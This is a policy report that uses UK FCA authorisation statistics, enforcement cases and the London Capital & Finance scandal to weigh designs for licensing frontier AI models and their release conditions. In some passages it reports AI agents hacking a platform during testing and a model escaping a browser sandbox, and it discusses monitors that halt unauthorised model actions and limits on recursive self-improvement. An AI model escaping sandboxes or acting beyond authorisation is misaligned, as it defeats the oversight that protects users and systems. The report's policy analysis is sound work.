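The FCA decided 97.8% of applications on time even while it had a backlog. An application affects that figure only once the FCA has decided it, so the share can stay high while a queue builds up, then fall when staff clear the oldest cases. That may be why the figure was lower in 2023–24 (95.9%), two years after the backlog, and in 2024–25 (96.6%). It rose to 98.0% in 2025–26.

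### How long a decision takes now

The FCA's *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26* covers January to March 2026:

| | New firm authorisation | Change in control |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 310 | 365 |
| Decided after the statutory limit | 5 | 1 |
| Share decided in time | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Fastest quarter took up to | 105 days | 18 days |
| Fastest half took up to | 138 days | 41 days |
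| Fastest three-quarters took up to | 183 days | 65 days |

These are calendar days from receipt, even for an incomplete application or notice, and they cover only firms that the FCA regulates alone.

Of the 310 decisions on new firms, 24 took longer than the new four- or ten-month target. The FCA (2026) said it had needed more time on some of these cases. Only one of the 1,221 change-in-control cases in the whole year was decided late, which the FCA attributed to an operational error. That purchase had presumably been deemed approved by the time the FCA decided.

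A new firm's typical wait also depends heavily on its business. The median was 241 days in consumer investments, the group that would probably include Alder Advice, and 124 days for consumer credit firms that wanted only a limited permission. Three-quarters of the consumer investments cases took at least 197 days, which is more than six months. Since the FCA decided nearly all applications from new firms within the statutory limit, most of those in consumer investments were probably incomplete when they arrived.

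The median time to decide on new firms' applications has also risen. It was 111 days in April to June 2025 (Financial Institutions News, 2025) and 138 days in early 2026. Over the same period, the share decided within the statutory limit rose from 97.9% to 98.4%. The FCA may have received harder applications in the later period, but a founder who looked only at the share decided on time would not have known that the typical wait had grown by almost four weeks.

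The FCA's overall figure of 99.2% of cases decided within existing statutory deadlines is even less useful to that founder, because new firms applying under Part 4A made up only about 4% of those cases. Most of the rest were applications about individuals, payment firms' agents and cancellations, which the FCA often decides much faster.

The colour ratings are hard to compare over time because the FCA has changed the thresholds. In 2022 it said it would rate its performance on authorisation green if it decided at least 98% of cases in time. It has since lowered the threshold to 95% for most types of application but kept it at 100% for change in control.

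The FCA also told more than 382 firms in 2025–26 that it was "minded to approve" them, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026). The total doesn't show how many of them later got permission or how long they waited.

These figures leave out some of the delay. Firms can now discuss their plans with the FCA before they apply, and more than 300 asked to do so in 2025–26. This may well lead to better applications and faster decisions. But if a firm spends three months in these discussions and gets an answer four months after applying, it has waited seven months, and the FCA's figures count only four. The figures also don't separate the time the FCA spent working on a case from the time it spent waiting for the applicant. And because they stop at the fastest three-quarters of cases, they reveal little about the slowest.

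The FCA has also made at least one mistake in its published data. It mixed up working days and calendar days when calculating results for some money-laundering registrations. It removed those results from its 2025–26 report and warned that earlier compliance figures might be inaccurate, although it said the quarterly figures for waiting times were correct.

### The industry's complaint

TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services firms, set out the industry's case against the regulators in *Improving regulatory efficiency on authorisations* (2023). It surveyed firms and spoke to more than 20 people in and around the industry. It complained that decisions could be slow and unpredictable, that regulators often missed statutory deadlines and that their reporting hid the extent of the delays. As a result, firms were spending more and losing confidence in the regulators.

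An industry body has an interest in faster approval, and "often" is a strong word if the FCA was late on about 2% of authorisations. The complaint about unpredictability is more convincing. Even in early 2026, a quarter of new firms got an answer within 105 days, while another quarter waited at least 183. A firm that doesn't know which group it will be in has to raise enough money to cover the longer wait.

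The FCA has met part of the complaint by publishing more detail every quarter. TheCityUK also wanted to know how long applications wait for a case officer, which the quarterly tables still don't show.

The FCA has replied to its critics that it has become faster and that applicants can help reduce delays. In *Screening for success*, Howard (2026), who runs the FCA's authorisations division, said it was moving quickly while maintaining high standards. At the same event, according to ACA's *Rethinking FCA Authorisation in a Growth-Focused Market*, she compared the regulator to airport security, where checks are necessary but can become quicker without becoming less safe. ACA, a consultancy that helps firms apply, took her message to be that delays now have more to do with the quality of applications than with the FCA's capacity.

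That is plausible for many firms, but those in some parts of the industry still find it very hard to get authorised. City AM's *FCA licence approvals slump* reported that the FCA closed 35 applications from would-be electronic money institutions in the nine months to June 2025 and approved only six. It approved none in the last three months of 2024. These firms hold customers' money electronically and make payments for them, under separate regulations from Part 4A.

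### Who gets through

In 2024–25 the FCA approved 1,109 of 1,784 applications from new firms, or 62%, according to its *Theme 1*. The breakdown below combines these approvals with the withdrawals, rejections and refusals in the FCA's *OE-M02*. A rejection means the application lacked the minimum information.

| Sector | Approved | Withdrawn | Rejected | Refused | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
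| Credit and lending | 598 | 268 | 76 | 7 | 63% |
| Insurance | 87 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| Wholesale | 124 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 79% |
| Consumer investments | 59 | 19 | 15 | 1 | 63% |
| Banking | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 45% |
| Payments and e-money | 19 | 108 | 39 | 0 | 11% |
| Cryptoasset registration | 4 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 11% |
| Other money-laundering registration | 213 | 51 | 12 | 0 | 77% |
| All | 1,109 | 506 | 157 | 12 | 62% |

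The last two kinds of registration fall outside Part 4A, as do most payments and e-money applications. The FCA's approval rate was about 67% without those three rows.

The FCA formally refused only 12 applications, or 0.7%. Five of the applicants had stopped answering its letters, and the other seven could not resolve its concerns. Of those seven, two had an unsuitable product or service, two had unsuitable senior managers, two raised doubts about the firm's own honesty or fitness, and one had inadequate systems.

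The FCA turns away between 0.7% and 38% of applicants. The upper figure counts every withdrawal and rejection as a refusal. The range can't be narrowed from the published totals, because they don't separate firms that expected a refusal from those that gave up for their own reasons.

In answer to a freedom of information request, the FCA disclosed that it had refused none of the 14 retail bank applications in its figures for 2020, but applicants had withdrawn eight of them. It seems unlikely that all eight withdrew for reasons unconnected with the regulator.

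MLex's *UK asset managers see best practices to get watchdog's authorization* (2026) reported that 40 applications were withdrawn between September 2024 and September 2025 because of poor or incomplete information. In the FCA's account of 2021–22, 65% of cryptoasset businesses had submitted poor applications, and the FCA registered none of them. Another 30% had applications that needed much more work, and nearly half of those businesses were registered. Only 5% had applications that were good enough from the start, and all of them were registered. A low approval rate may therefore reflect the applicants as much as the regulator, particularly in a sector new to regulation.

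Withdrawals by new firms fell from 809 in 2023–24 to 389 in 2025–26. The FCA's *Theme 1* attributes this to better guidance and more contact before firms apply. If so, some weak firms have improved their plans, while others may have given up before applying and so no longer appear in the figures.

There is even less evidence on change in control. The FCA's *OE-M01* records 1,376 approvals in 2024–25, up from 1,251 the year before, but the matching table of withdrawals and refusals covers only new firms, so an approval rate cannot be calculated. The figures also do not show how many buyers backed out when the FCA raised concerns, or how many deals it approved with conditions.

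These figures can't show whether the FCA keeps out the right firms, because nobody can observe how the unsuccessful applicants would have behaved. It would be easier to count how many approved firms later harmed their customers, but the published tables don't link approvals to what happened afterwards.

### Three firms that broke their conditions

The best evidence on whether firms obey conditions comes from three companies that had each accepted a voluntary requirement not to take on certain high-risk customers.

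CB Payments, part of the Coinbase group, lets customers deposit ordinary money in electronic wallets and use it to trade cryptoassets through other companies in the group. The FCA found significant weaknesses in CB Payments' controls against financial crime. In October 2020 the company accepted a requirement not to take on new high-risk customers until it had dealt with those weaknesses.

It then took on 13,416 of them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling in FCA Investigation into CB Payments Limited*. About 31% of these customers deposited a total of $24.9 million, as Caproasia's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Fines Cryptocurrency Platform Coinbase Subsidiary CB Payments* (2024) reported. The breaches continued on and off until October 2023, and nobody discovered them for almost two years. The company had failed to think of all the ways a customer could open an account, so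 its controls blocked only some of them.

In July 2024 the FCA fined CB Payments just over £3.5 million. Mishcon de Reya's *FCA levies fine for repeated VREQ breaches* (2024) explains that the fine would have been more than £5 million if the company had not settled early. The FCA (2024) said the company had repeatedly breached its voluntary requirement (VREQ) and so increased the risk that criminals would use the company to launder money. The FCA brought the case under the Electronic Money Regulations 2011, so this was not a Part 4A requirement, although it worked in much the same way.

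Starling Bank's case was larger. The FCA reviewed controls against financial crime at several app-based banks in 2021 and had serious concerns about Starling's. In September 2021 Starling agreed to stop opening accounts for new and existing high-risk customers while it improved its controls. By November 2023 it had opened more than 54,000 accounts for about 49,000 such customers. In September 2024 the FCA fined it nearly £29 million for breaching the agreement and for failings in its checks on whether customers were under financial sanctions.

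Monzo grew from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to more than 5.8 million in 2022. Its early checks were so weak that it accepted people who gave Buckingham Palace or 10 Downing Street as their address. From August 2020 a requirement barred it from opening accounts for high-risk customers, but by June 2022 it had signed up more than 34,000 of them. In July 2025 the FCA fined it £21.1 million, partly for the weak checks that had led to the requirement.

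| | CB Payments | Starling Bank | Monzo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the requirement | October 2020 | September 2021 | August 2020 |
| High-risk customers taken on in breach | 13,416 | About 49,000 | More than 34,000 |
| Breaches continued until | October 2023 | November 2023 | June 2022 |
| Fine | £3.5 million | £29.0 million | £21.1 million |

In all three cases the restriction was simple to state but difficult to apply. The firm had to use its own software and staff to sort thousands of customers into high-risk and ordinary ones. The FCA had imposed the restriction because it doubted the firm's controls, but it then had to rely on those same controls to enforce it. This suggests that a regulator that restricted an AI model to vetted users would have the same problem if it left the vetting to a developer whose checks it already distrusted.

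The FCA fined Monzo almost five years after its requirement began, and the other two after three years or more. It can act faster when it wants to stop a firm from doing something, but a fine years after the breach does not help anyone harmed in the meantime. It may still deter other firms, since £29 million is a large fine for a badly designed block on new accounts.

Three cases can't show how often firms break their conditions, because they include only breaches that the FCA found and chose to punish. Thousands of other firms may be obeying their conditions, and some may be breaking them undetected, as CB Payments did for nearly two years. The FCA reported 148 "intervention outcomes" for 2025–26, but did not say how many of them were requirements or how many of the firms complied. All three companies were also already trading and had many customers when they accepted the restriction. A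 firm that starts small under a cap, like a bank in mobilisation, may find it easier to comply because it has fewer customers to check.

### London Capital & Finance

Authorisation can also do harm by making people trust a firm too much. London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold bonds to the public, some of them paying 8% a year, and lent most of the money to other companies. Like Cedar Ales, it didn't need permission to issue its own bonds. The FCA had authorised LCF in 2016 for other activities, such as advising companies on raising finance, but LCF did little or none of that work.

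LCF could nevertheless truthfully tell the public that the FCA had authorised it. Many people took this to mean that its bonds were safe, although the FCA had not approved them and the compensation scheme did not normally cover them. When LCF collapsed in January 2019, it owed about £237 million to 11,625 bondholders, some of whom had put in their life savings or pension money.

Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, investigated the FCA's handling of London Capital & Finance (LCF) and concluded, in a report published in December 2020, that the FCA had not supervised it effectively. She found that FCA staff had paid too little attention to LCF's unregulated activities, which made up nearly all of its business, and had too little training to spot signs of fraud in a firm's accounts. When LCF repeatedly broke the rules on financial promotions, staff treated each breach separately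 and did not consider what the pattern meant.

The FCA had received warnings about LCF. A financial adviser wrote to it in 2015, before it authorised the company. The FCA did not order LCF to withdraw its advertising until December 2018, a few weeks before the collapse.

The FCA apologised and accepted all nine of Gloster's recommendations to it. The state had never approved the bonds, but the Treasury used taxpayers' money to pay most bondholders who had received nothing from the compensation scheme 80% of what they had invested, up to £68,000 each.

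The FCA also now checks applicants for financial irregularities and considers the whole of a firm's business, including the unregulated parts. It said this extra scrutiny raised the share of firms it did not authorise from 1 in 14 in 2020–21 to 1 in 5 in 2021–22, and contributed to that year's delays. Nobody can tell how many of the extra firms would have collapsed as LCF did. But some of the delay that the industry complained about came from checks that the FCA should already have been making.

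The scandal had more to do with supervision than with the decision to authorise LCF. One case can't show how common this kind of misplaced trust is, but Gloster's findings suggest that it is most dangerous when a firm needs permission for one activity and makes its money from another. A developer with permission to launch one AI model could presumably benefit in the same way if customers assumed that the regulator had also checked its other products.

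According to ACA, the FCA now wants to be the first place people go to find out whether a firm is genuine and authorised, and it has launched an online Firm Checker for this purpose. The tool should help people avoid criminals who falsely claim to be authorised. It would not have been enough to protect someone considering LCF's bonds in 2018, because LCF was authorised.

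## What would need permission in a frontier AI regime, and how long a decision could take

Many of LCF's customers misunderstood what the FCA had authorised. A law that required permission for frontier AI would have to make clear from the start whether the regulator was approving a company, a model or both.

Suppose Fir Labs, a hypothetical developer in California, wants to offer a frontier model called Fir 3 to people in the UK. Parliament could choose between three designs, which are inferences from how the FCA's gateways work:

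- A developer licence. Fir Labs gets permission once, for the business of offering frontier models, much as a firm gets authorisation.
- Model clearance. Fir Labs gets permission for Fir 3, and needs it again for Fir 4 or for a major change to Fir 3, much as a buyer needs approval for each financial firm it acquires.
- Both. Fir Labs holds a standing licence and also gives notice of each significant model, which it cannot launch until the regulator approves.

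### Judging the company or the model

Before granting a developer licence, the regulator would look at how Fir Labs tests its models, how it protects the weights from theft, how many people it employs on safety, and whether it admits when something goes wrong. Most of this stays the same from one model to the next, so it makes sense to check it thoroughly once and then monitor it. The decision could take several months without delaying a launch if Fir Labs applied early enough.

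But a licence alone would leave Fir Labs to judge each new model itself. Developers told MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and decide themselves whether their systems meet them. A regulator could refuse to license a developer whose threshold was too loose, but it still wouldn't know whether Fir 3 met Fir Labs' threshold.

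Model clearance solves this because the regulator examines Fir 3, but Parliament then has to define when an altered model counts as a new one. The equivalent question is easy for change in control, since a buyer can count its shares and see whether it has reached 20%. Nobody can count capability that way, because how well a model breaks into computer systems depends on which systems the testers choose, what tools they give it and how long they let it try.

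The rule on shares is based on the buyer's total holding, a feature worth copying. Suppose the regulator scores hacking ability out of 100 and requires a notice whenever a version scores at least 10 points more than the one before. Fir Labs could release five updates, each 8 points better than the last, and gain 40 points without sending a notice. If the law compared each version with the last one the regulator had examined, Fir Labs would have to send a notice for the second update.

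If the UK used both, the regulator could check the company's systems when it granted the licence and concentrate on the model when a notice arrived. It would already know the people involved, which should save time. But it would need staff who can judge a company and others who can test a model, and Fir Labs would have to satisfy both groups.

The three designs would treat some awkward cases differently:

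| Case | Developer licence | Model clearance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir Labs corrects some arithmetic errors in Fir 3 | No new permission | Depends on the definition of a new model | Fir Labs records the change but sends no notice |
| It lets some customers use Fir 3 without the usual block on hacking | No new permission, unless the licence forbids the change | Permission needed only if safeguards count as part of the model | Notice needed |
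| It uses Fir 4 to write its own software before launch | The licence can include rules on this | Outside the rule, if the rule applies only to launches | The licence can include rules on this |
| It has no UK office | It must apply if the law covers offers to UK users | The same | The same |

### Small updates and changed safeguards

Developers often change hosted models. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, point out that AI never reaches the market in a final version, and they want any AI Act to take account of this. If every update needed clearance, Fir Labs might discover that a trick question gets Fir 3 to explain how to make a weapon, and have to wait weeks for permission to fix it. Developers would need to be free to fix safety faults first and tell the regulator afterwards.

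A change in safeguards can matter more than new training. When Fir Labs switches off the block on hacking for a few hundred security companies, the weights may not change, but those customers have a more dangerous product. Permission should therefore cover the model together with its safeguards and the people who can use it. The Commons committee seems to agree. According to SCL, it wants a reassessment after any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use.

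A simple rule requiring permission to loosen safeguards, but not to tighten them, would work most of the time. But a new filter might catch more questions about weapons and fewer about hacking, and somebody would have to decide whether that was tighter or looser. If Fir Labs held a licence, the regulator could let it decide, require it to record its reasons, and penalise it if those reasons turned out to be bad.

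### Use inside the company

A rule that covered only launches would leave a large gap, because it would not apply to Fir 4 while Fir Labs was still testing it or using it to write software. Miller recalls in *Cyber security* that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were being tested at the time. According to Byrne's transcript, the directors wrote in the AISI letter that Burnham read to MPs that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

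The Commons committee wants safeguards during development and a regulator that can pause high-risk training and testing. A developer licence suits this better than model clearance because it can include rules on Fir Labs' daily work, even when the lab has no model ready to launch.

Parliament could also create a separate gateway for some internal uses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. He suggests a waiting period before a company uses a powerful model to develop its successor. This would restrict internal use whether or not the company had launched the model.

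Either approach would be hard for the UK to enforce if Fir Labs did all its work in California. The UK could ban Fir Labs from selling in Britain unless it followed the rules on internal use, but a developer that could do without British customers could ignore those rules.

### A developer with no UK office

The FCA's threshold conditions require a UK company to have its head office in the UK. Requiring the same of every AI developer would exclude nearly all the companies that matter, since most are American or Chinese. Parliament would do better to regulate the offering of models to people in the UK, wherever the developer is based.

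Fir Labs might comply to keep its British customers. If it didn't, the regulator might have nobody in Britain to fine, and would have to put pressure on the customers instead.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already takes this approach to some extent. Smith reads the government's October amendment to mean that a developer could come within the Bill's scope as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Lord Holmes, quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, warned that other government amendments would let ministers set up a referral scheme that might require companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them.

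That would be a gateway for buyers, and it could work even if the seller had no presence in Britain. It would do little about a student who downloads an open-weight model from a foreign website.

Foreign developers might also decide that releasing models in Britain was not worth the effort. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She attributes this to regulatory friction. Since Britain has no frontier AI statute, the 7% must come from other laws or from commercial decisions, but a compulsory wait would presumably raise it.

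### Twelve weeks

The FCA has 60 working days to assess a change in control, which is 12 weeks if there are no bank holidays. Anthropic launched the model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, 12 weeks later.

Suppose a UK regulator with the FCA's timetable had acknowledged a complete notice for Fable 5 on launch day. Because of the August bank holiday, the regulator's last day to decide would have been 1 September, the day Fable 5's replacement was released. British users might have had to wait until then for Fable 5.

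Other time limits would have ended on these dates:

| Time limit, starting on 9 June 2026 | Last day to decide |
|---|---|
| 20 working days | 6 July |
| 35 working days | 27 July |
| 60 working days, as for change in control | 1 September |
| Four months, as the Financial Services and Markets Bill proposes for complete applications from new firms | 8 October |
| 60 working days plus the longest interruption | 13 October |
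| Six months, the present limit for complete applications from new firms | 8 December |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the median time a model leads its capability index at about seven weeks. If that pace continues, a regulator that regularly took the full 60 working days (12 weeks) would usually be approving a model that was no longer the best.

If every developer had to wait equally long, none would fall behind a competitor in Britain, but British users would always be 12 weeks behind Americans. A company that uses a model to sort invoices might hardly notice, but security teams could suffer more because they have to find weaknesses before attackers do. Smith gives an example from October, when someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. An attacker abroad could use a better model without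 waiting for a British regulator to approve it.

These limits are maximums. The FCA decided half its change-in-control cases within 41 calendar days in early 2026, and an AI regulator could save time by starting work before the notice arrived. AISI already tests some major American models before their release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Fir Labs could hand over a nearly finished model while still running its own tests. The regulator would then have to repeat some of its work on the final version, in case late training had changed how the model behaved.

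A limit of 20 working days would take up four of the seven weeks that a typical leading model stays ahead. That delay seems reasonable for a model that could do serious harm, if four weeks is long enough to test it. Four weeks may be too short for a model with unfamiliar abilities, and the limit would then lead to either weak tests or many interruptions.

The time limit for a developer licence matters much less, because Fir Labs would go through the wait only once, even if the regulator took six months.

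### When the regulator runs out of time

A new regulator would probably be short of testers. The Commons committee wants it to be separate from AISI, so it would not automatically get AISI's staff and might have to compete with AISI and the developers for testers. Government spending on testing also varies widely. The American testing body gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

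Suppose the regulator has three teams, each of which needs 30 working days to examine one model. It can finish six models in 60 working days. Ten notices arrive on the same morning, and no more come for a while. The result depends on what the law provides if the regulator does not decide in time:

| | Silence counts as approval | Silence means no permission yet |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined by day 60 | 6 | 6 |
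| Models free to launch without a full examination | 4 | 0 |
| Models still waiting after day 60 | 0 | 4 |
| Day on which the last developer gets an answer | 60 | 120 |

If ten more notices arrived every 60 working days, deemed approval would let another four models through each time. Without it, the queue would grow by four each time, reaching 16 developers after four rounds, or nearly a year.

Each rule would also change how people behave. With deemed approval, officials would want to examine the most dangerous models first, but would have to guess which those were. As the deadline approached, they might object on weak grounds or decide that a notice was incomplete, as some in the financial industry suspect the FCA and PRA of doing. Developers might all send their notices just before Christmas.

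If the regulator's silence meant no permission, developers would complain to ministers, who would have to choose between paying for more testers and pressing the regulator to approve models faster. A developer with a harmless model would wait as long as one with a dangerous model, unless the regulator sorted applications well by risk.

Parliament could also make silence count as a formal refusal. Fir Labs could then go to a tribunal on day 61, which a new financial firm that has heard nothing cannot do. But the tribunal would have to decide about a model that nobody independent had finished testing, so it might well send the case back to the regulator that had lacked the time to assess it.

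Under a draft US law, a developer may launch if testing overruns. This protects companies from an agency that is slow or deliberately obstructive, but it also lets a government weaken the gateway without changing the law, by not paying for enough testers. On a budget of $10 million a year, the agency might have too few testers even if nobody intended that.

Deemed approval is less risky in finance than it sounds, because the FCA can still object to a controller later. An AI regulator could similarly order Fir Labs to suspend a hosted model a month after the regulator missed its own deadline, but it could not recall published weights. If the UK adopted deemed approval at all, it could therefore limit the rule to hosted models and require an actual decision before a developer publishes any weights. This is an inference from the FCA's rules, although the Commons committee does treat irreversible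 releases as a separate problem that needs stronger safeguards.

### What the two parliamentary committees want

The Commons committee's proposal comes closest to a gateway. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers' obligations would apply to designated high-risk systems.

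This looks like model clearance combined with strong powers over development. It would allow decisions between approval and refusal, because the committee wants restrictions as well as suspensions where developers cannot adequately control the risks.

But a power to prohibit deployment is not necessarily a gateway. Under a gateway, Fir Labs would break the law by launching Fir 3 without permission, whereas under a power to prohibit alone, it could launch unless the regulator stopped it in time. The committee wants independent scrutiny of a safety assessment before a developer deploys a high-risk system. A bill would need to settle whether the regulator must approve that assessment, how long it has to decide, and what happens if it doesn't respond. SCL does not report on any of these points.

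The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate the rest according to risk. Its report also discusses prior approval for high-risk activities, which would mean that an activity needs permission, rather than a developer or a model. For example, the committee heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. A general-purpose model could be harmless in an office but harmful in a prison, and a regulator would miss this if it tested only the model.

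The Joint Committee also wants to make developers responsible for more of the harm. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations would put due diligence duties on companies that develop AI as well as those that use it. Ludlam and colleagues report that the committee wants a statutory body that could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, but they doubt that a single body would know enough about every sector, from healthcare to legal services. The government's reply was due by 14 November.

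### Whether financial regulation could do the job

The FCA also regulates activities. In the Mills Review of how AI could change retail financial services, it has had to consider whether financial regulation should cover general-purpose models.

The case for including them is straightforward. Suppose a woman asks Fir 3 where to put her pension, and it recommends a particular fund. A human adviser who did this for a living would need authorisation. If Fir Labs doesn't need it, she has less protection when she uses the model than she would with Alder Advice, and Alder has to compete with a company that doesn't bear the costs of authorisation.

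But if Fir Labs did need authorisation, the FCA would be supervising a company whose model is mostly used to write emails and software. The FCA can judge pension advice but has no special knowledge of hacking or biological weapons. As with LCF, customers might also assume that the FCA had checked the rest of the business. Financial regulation could sensibly cover Fir 3's use in finance, but permission to launch the model would presumably have to come from another body.

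### The government's clause

The government's October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is much narrower than either committee's plan, though people disagree about how narrow. Smith reads it as including powers to inspect and test, with sanctions for companies that refuse. Miller, who runs an AI security business, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

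The two descriptions are compatible if inspections and tests are ways of finding out about an incident. Telecompaper's account is also about incidents, so it fits Miller's reading better. When MPs debated the Bill in November, the minister seemed unsure how the clause would work. Dame Chi Onwurah asked for an example of something it would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

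On either reading, Fir Labs would not need permission to launch anything. Some peers wanted to go further. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator, which the government rejected, as Mondaq reports.

In an October speech, Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, complained to ITPro that the measures he announced included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The government's more recent plans concentrate on common standards. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. A regulator could use such standards to decide whether to approve a model, but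 the standards would not oblige anyone to ask for approval.

### Two American proposals

Amodei thinks legislation should contain five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, the speed limits on self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Together with the government's authority to block unsafe models, these would cover both the company and the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports independent audits of risk assessments, but he asks who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. He also worries that a company could satisfy the letter of the law with a document it did not really follow.

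Amodei also argues that a company should not escape liability just because it has complied with AI legislation. Any permission system would need a rule like this, especially if it allowed deemed approval. Otherwise Fir Labs could defend itself in court by citing the regulator's approval of a model that no official had examined.

California's state government has proposed an emergency power instead. Its report of 16 November, summarised in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, recommends letting officials halt a model if they have strong evidence that it is about to cause a catastrophe or that people may well lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Licensed private organisations would test models continuously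 and give the state their unredacted findings. The state legislature would have to approve these proposals.

| Proposal | What the decision would cover | Who would decide | Timing | Options short of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | Designated high-risk systems, including during development | A new regulator, within limits from ministers | SCL mentions no deadline | Delay or restrictions |
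| Joint Committee on Human Rights | AI systems in all sectors, and high-risk activities | A new statutory body | Tests before systems reach the market | Rules that depend on the risk |
| October clause | AI incidents and, on Smith's reading, tests of models | Ministers | No permission needed before launch | Orders to provide information or run tests |
| Amodei | Unsafe models, and the use of a model to build its successor | The US government | A possible wait of 60 to 90 days before building a successor | Audits, evaluators and speed limits |
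| California | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat | State officials, subject to the courts | Immediate | The least restrictive measure that works |

An emergency power like California's could exist alongside any of the three designs, because a regulator might learn something alarming a week after approving Fir 3. But if it were the only safeguard, the state would have to act to stop any dangerous model. If officials were too few or too slow to notice a threat, the model would stay available, just as it would if they missed a deadline under deemed approval.

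## What conditions on a model's release could require

If a UK regulator approved Fir 3 with conditions, it would have to write terms that Fir Labs could follow and that officials could check. The FCA can order Alder not to hold client money and then look at Alder's bank statements. Most of the evidence an AI regulator wanted would be on the developer's servers, so the regulator would need to work out how to check each term before imposing it.

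### Eight terms and how to check them

The release conditions below are inferences from the FCA's limitations and requirements and from what AI developers already do. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to break into it.

| Term | Example | How the regulator could check | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Security teams only | Compare the accounts with the list of approved teams | A marketing agency has an account |
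| Which functions are available | The model may find flaws but not write exploits | Ask for an exploit from an ordinary account | The model writes one that works |
| Which safeguards stay on | A filter screens every conversation for hacking | Inspect the settings and repeat the original tests | Fir Labs turns the filter off for a big customer |
| Identity checks | Fir Labs verifies each organisation and named user | Apply for access with false papers | A company that does not exist gets an account |
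| Monitoring and incident reports | Fir Labs keeps logs and reports serious misuse within a day | Plant fake attempts at misuse and count how many Fir Labs notices | Staff find an attack on Monday and report it on Friday |
| No publication of weights | The weights stay on named servers | Inspect security and records of who has copied files | Fir Labs gives a partner a copy |
| A cap on users | 200 organisations | Count the accounts and ask who is behind them | One customer resells access to 50 others |
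| An expiry date | Six months | Try to use the model the day after | It still answers |

Officials could carry out some of these checks without Fir Labs' help by testing the model through an ordinary account. They would need access to the company's systems to check the logs, filters and weights, so the permission would have to include a right to inspect those systems.

Planted tests would be most useful for monitoring. If Fir Labs reports no misuse for three months, either nobody has misused Fir 3 or Fir Labs has failed to notice. If Fir Labs catches only 10 of 50 planted attempts at misuse, the regulator should not find the clean record reassuring.

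A regulator that doubted Fir Labs' identity checks could choose someone else to carry them out, to avoid the problem the FCA had with Starling and Monzo.

### Restrictions that developers have chosen

Developers already release models on terms like these. OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

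Given the right tools and access, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which Astra broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

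On 3 September OpenAI launched Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch the model could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but that OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits.

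OpenAI also made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered high-risk. It added an automatic monitor to all outside use in which the model operates tools. The monitor can stop a task if it detects signs that the model is doing something unauthorised. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Anthropic released one model under two names on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1. On most interfaces, when its filters flag a request about hacking, an older, weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic began with life scientists and planned to relax the cybersecurity safeguards for approved users soon afterwards.

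A regulator could model a release condition on one of Anthropic's limits, which is precise enough for an official to test in an afternoon. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, the readable text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. This favours defenders, who normally have their own source code, over attackers, who often don't have it.

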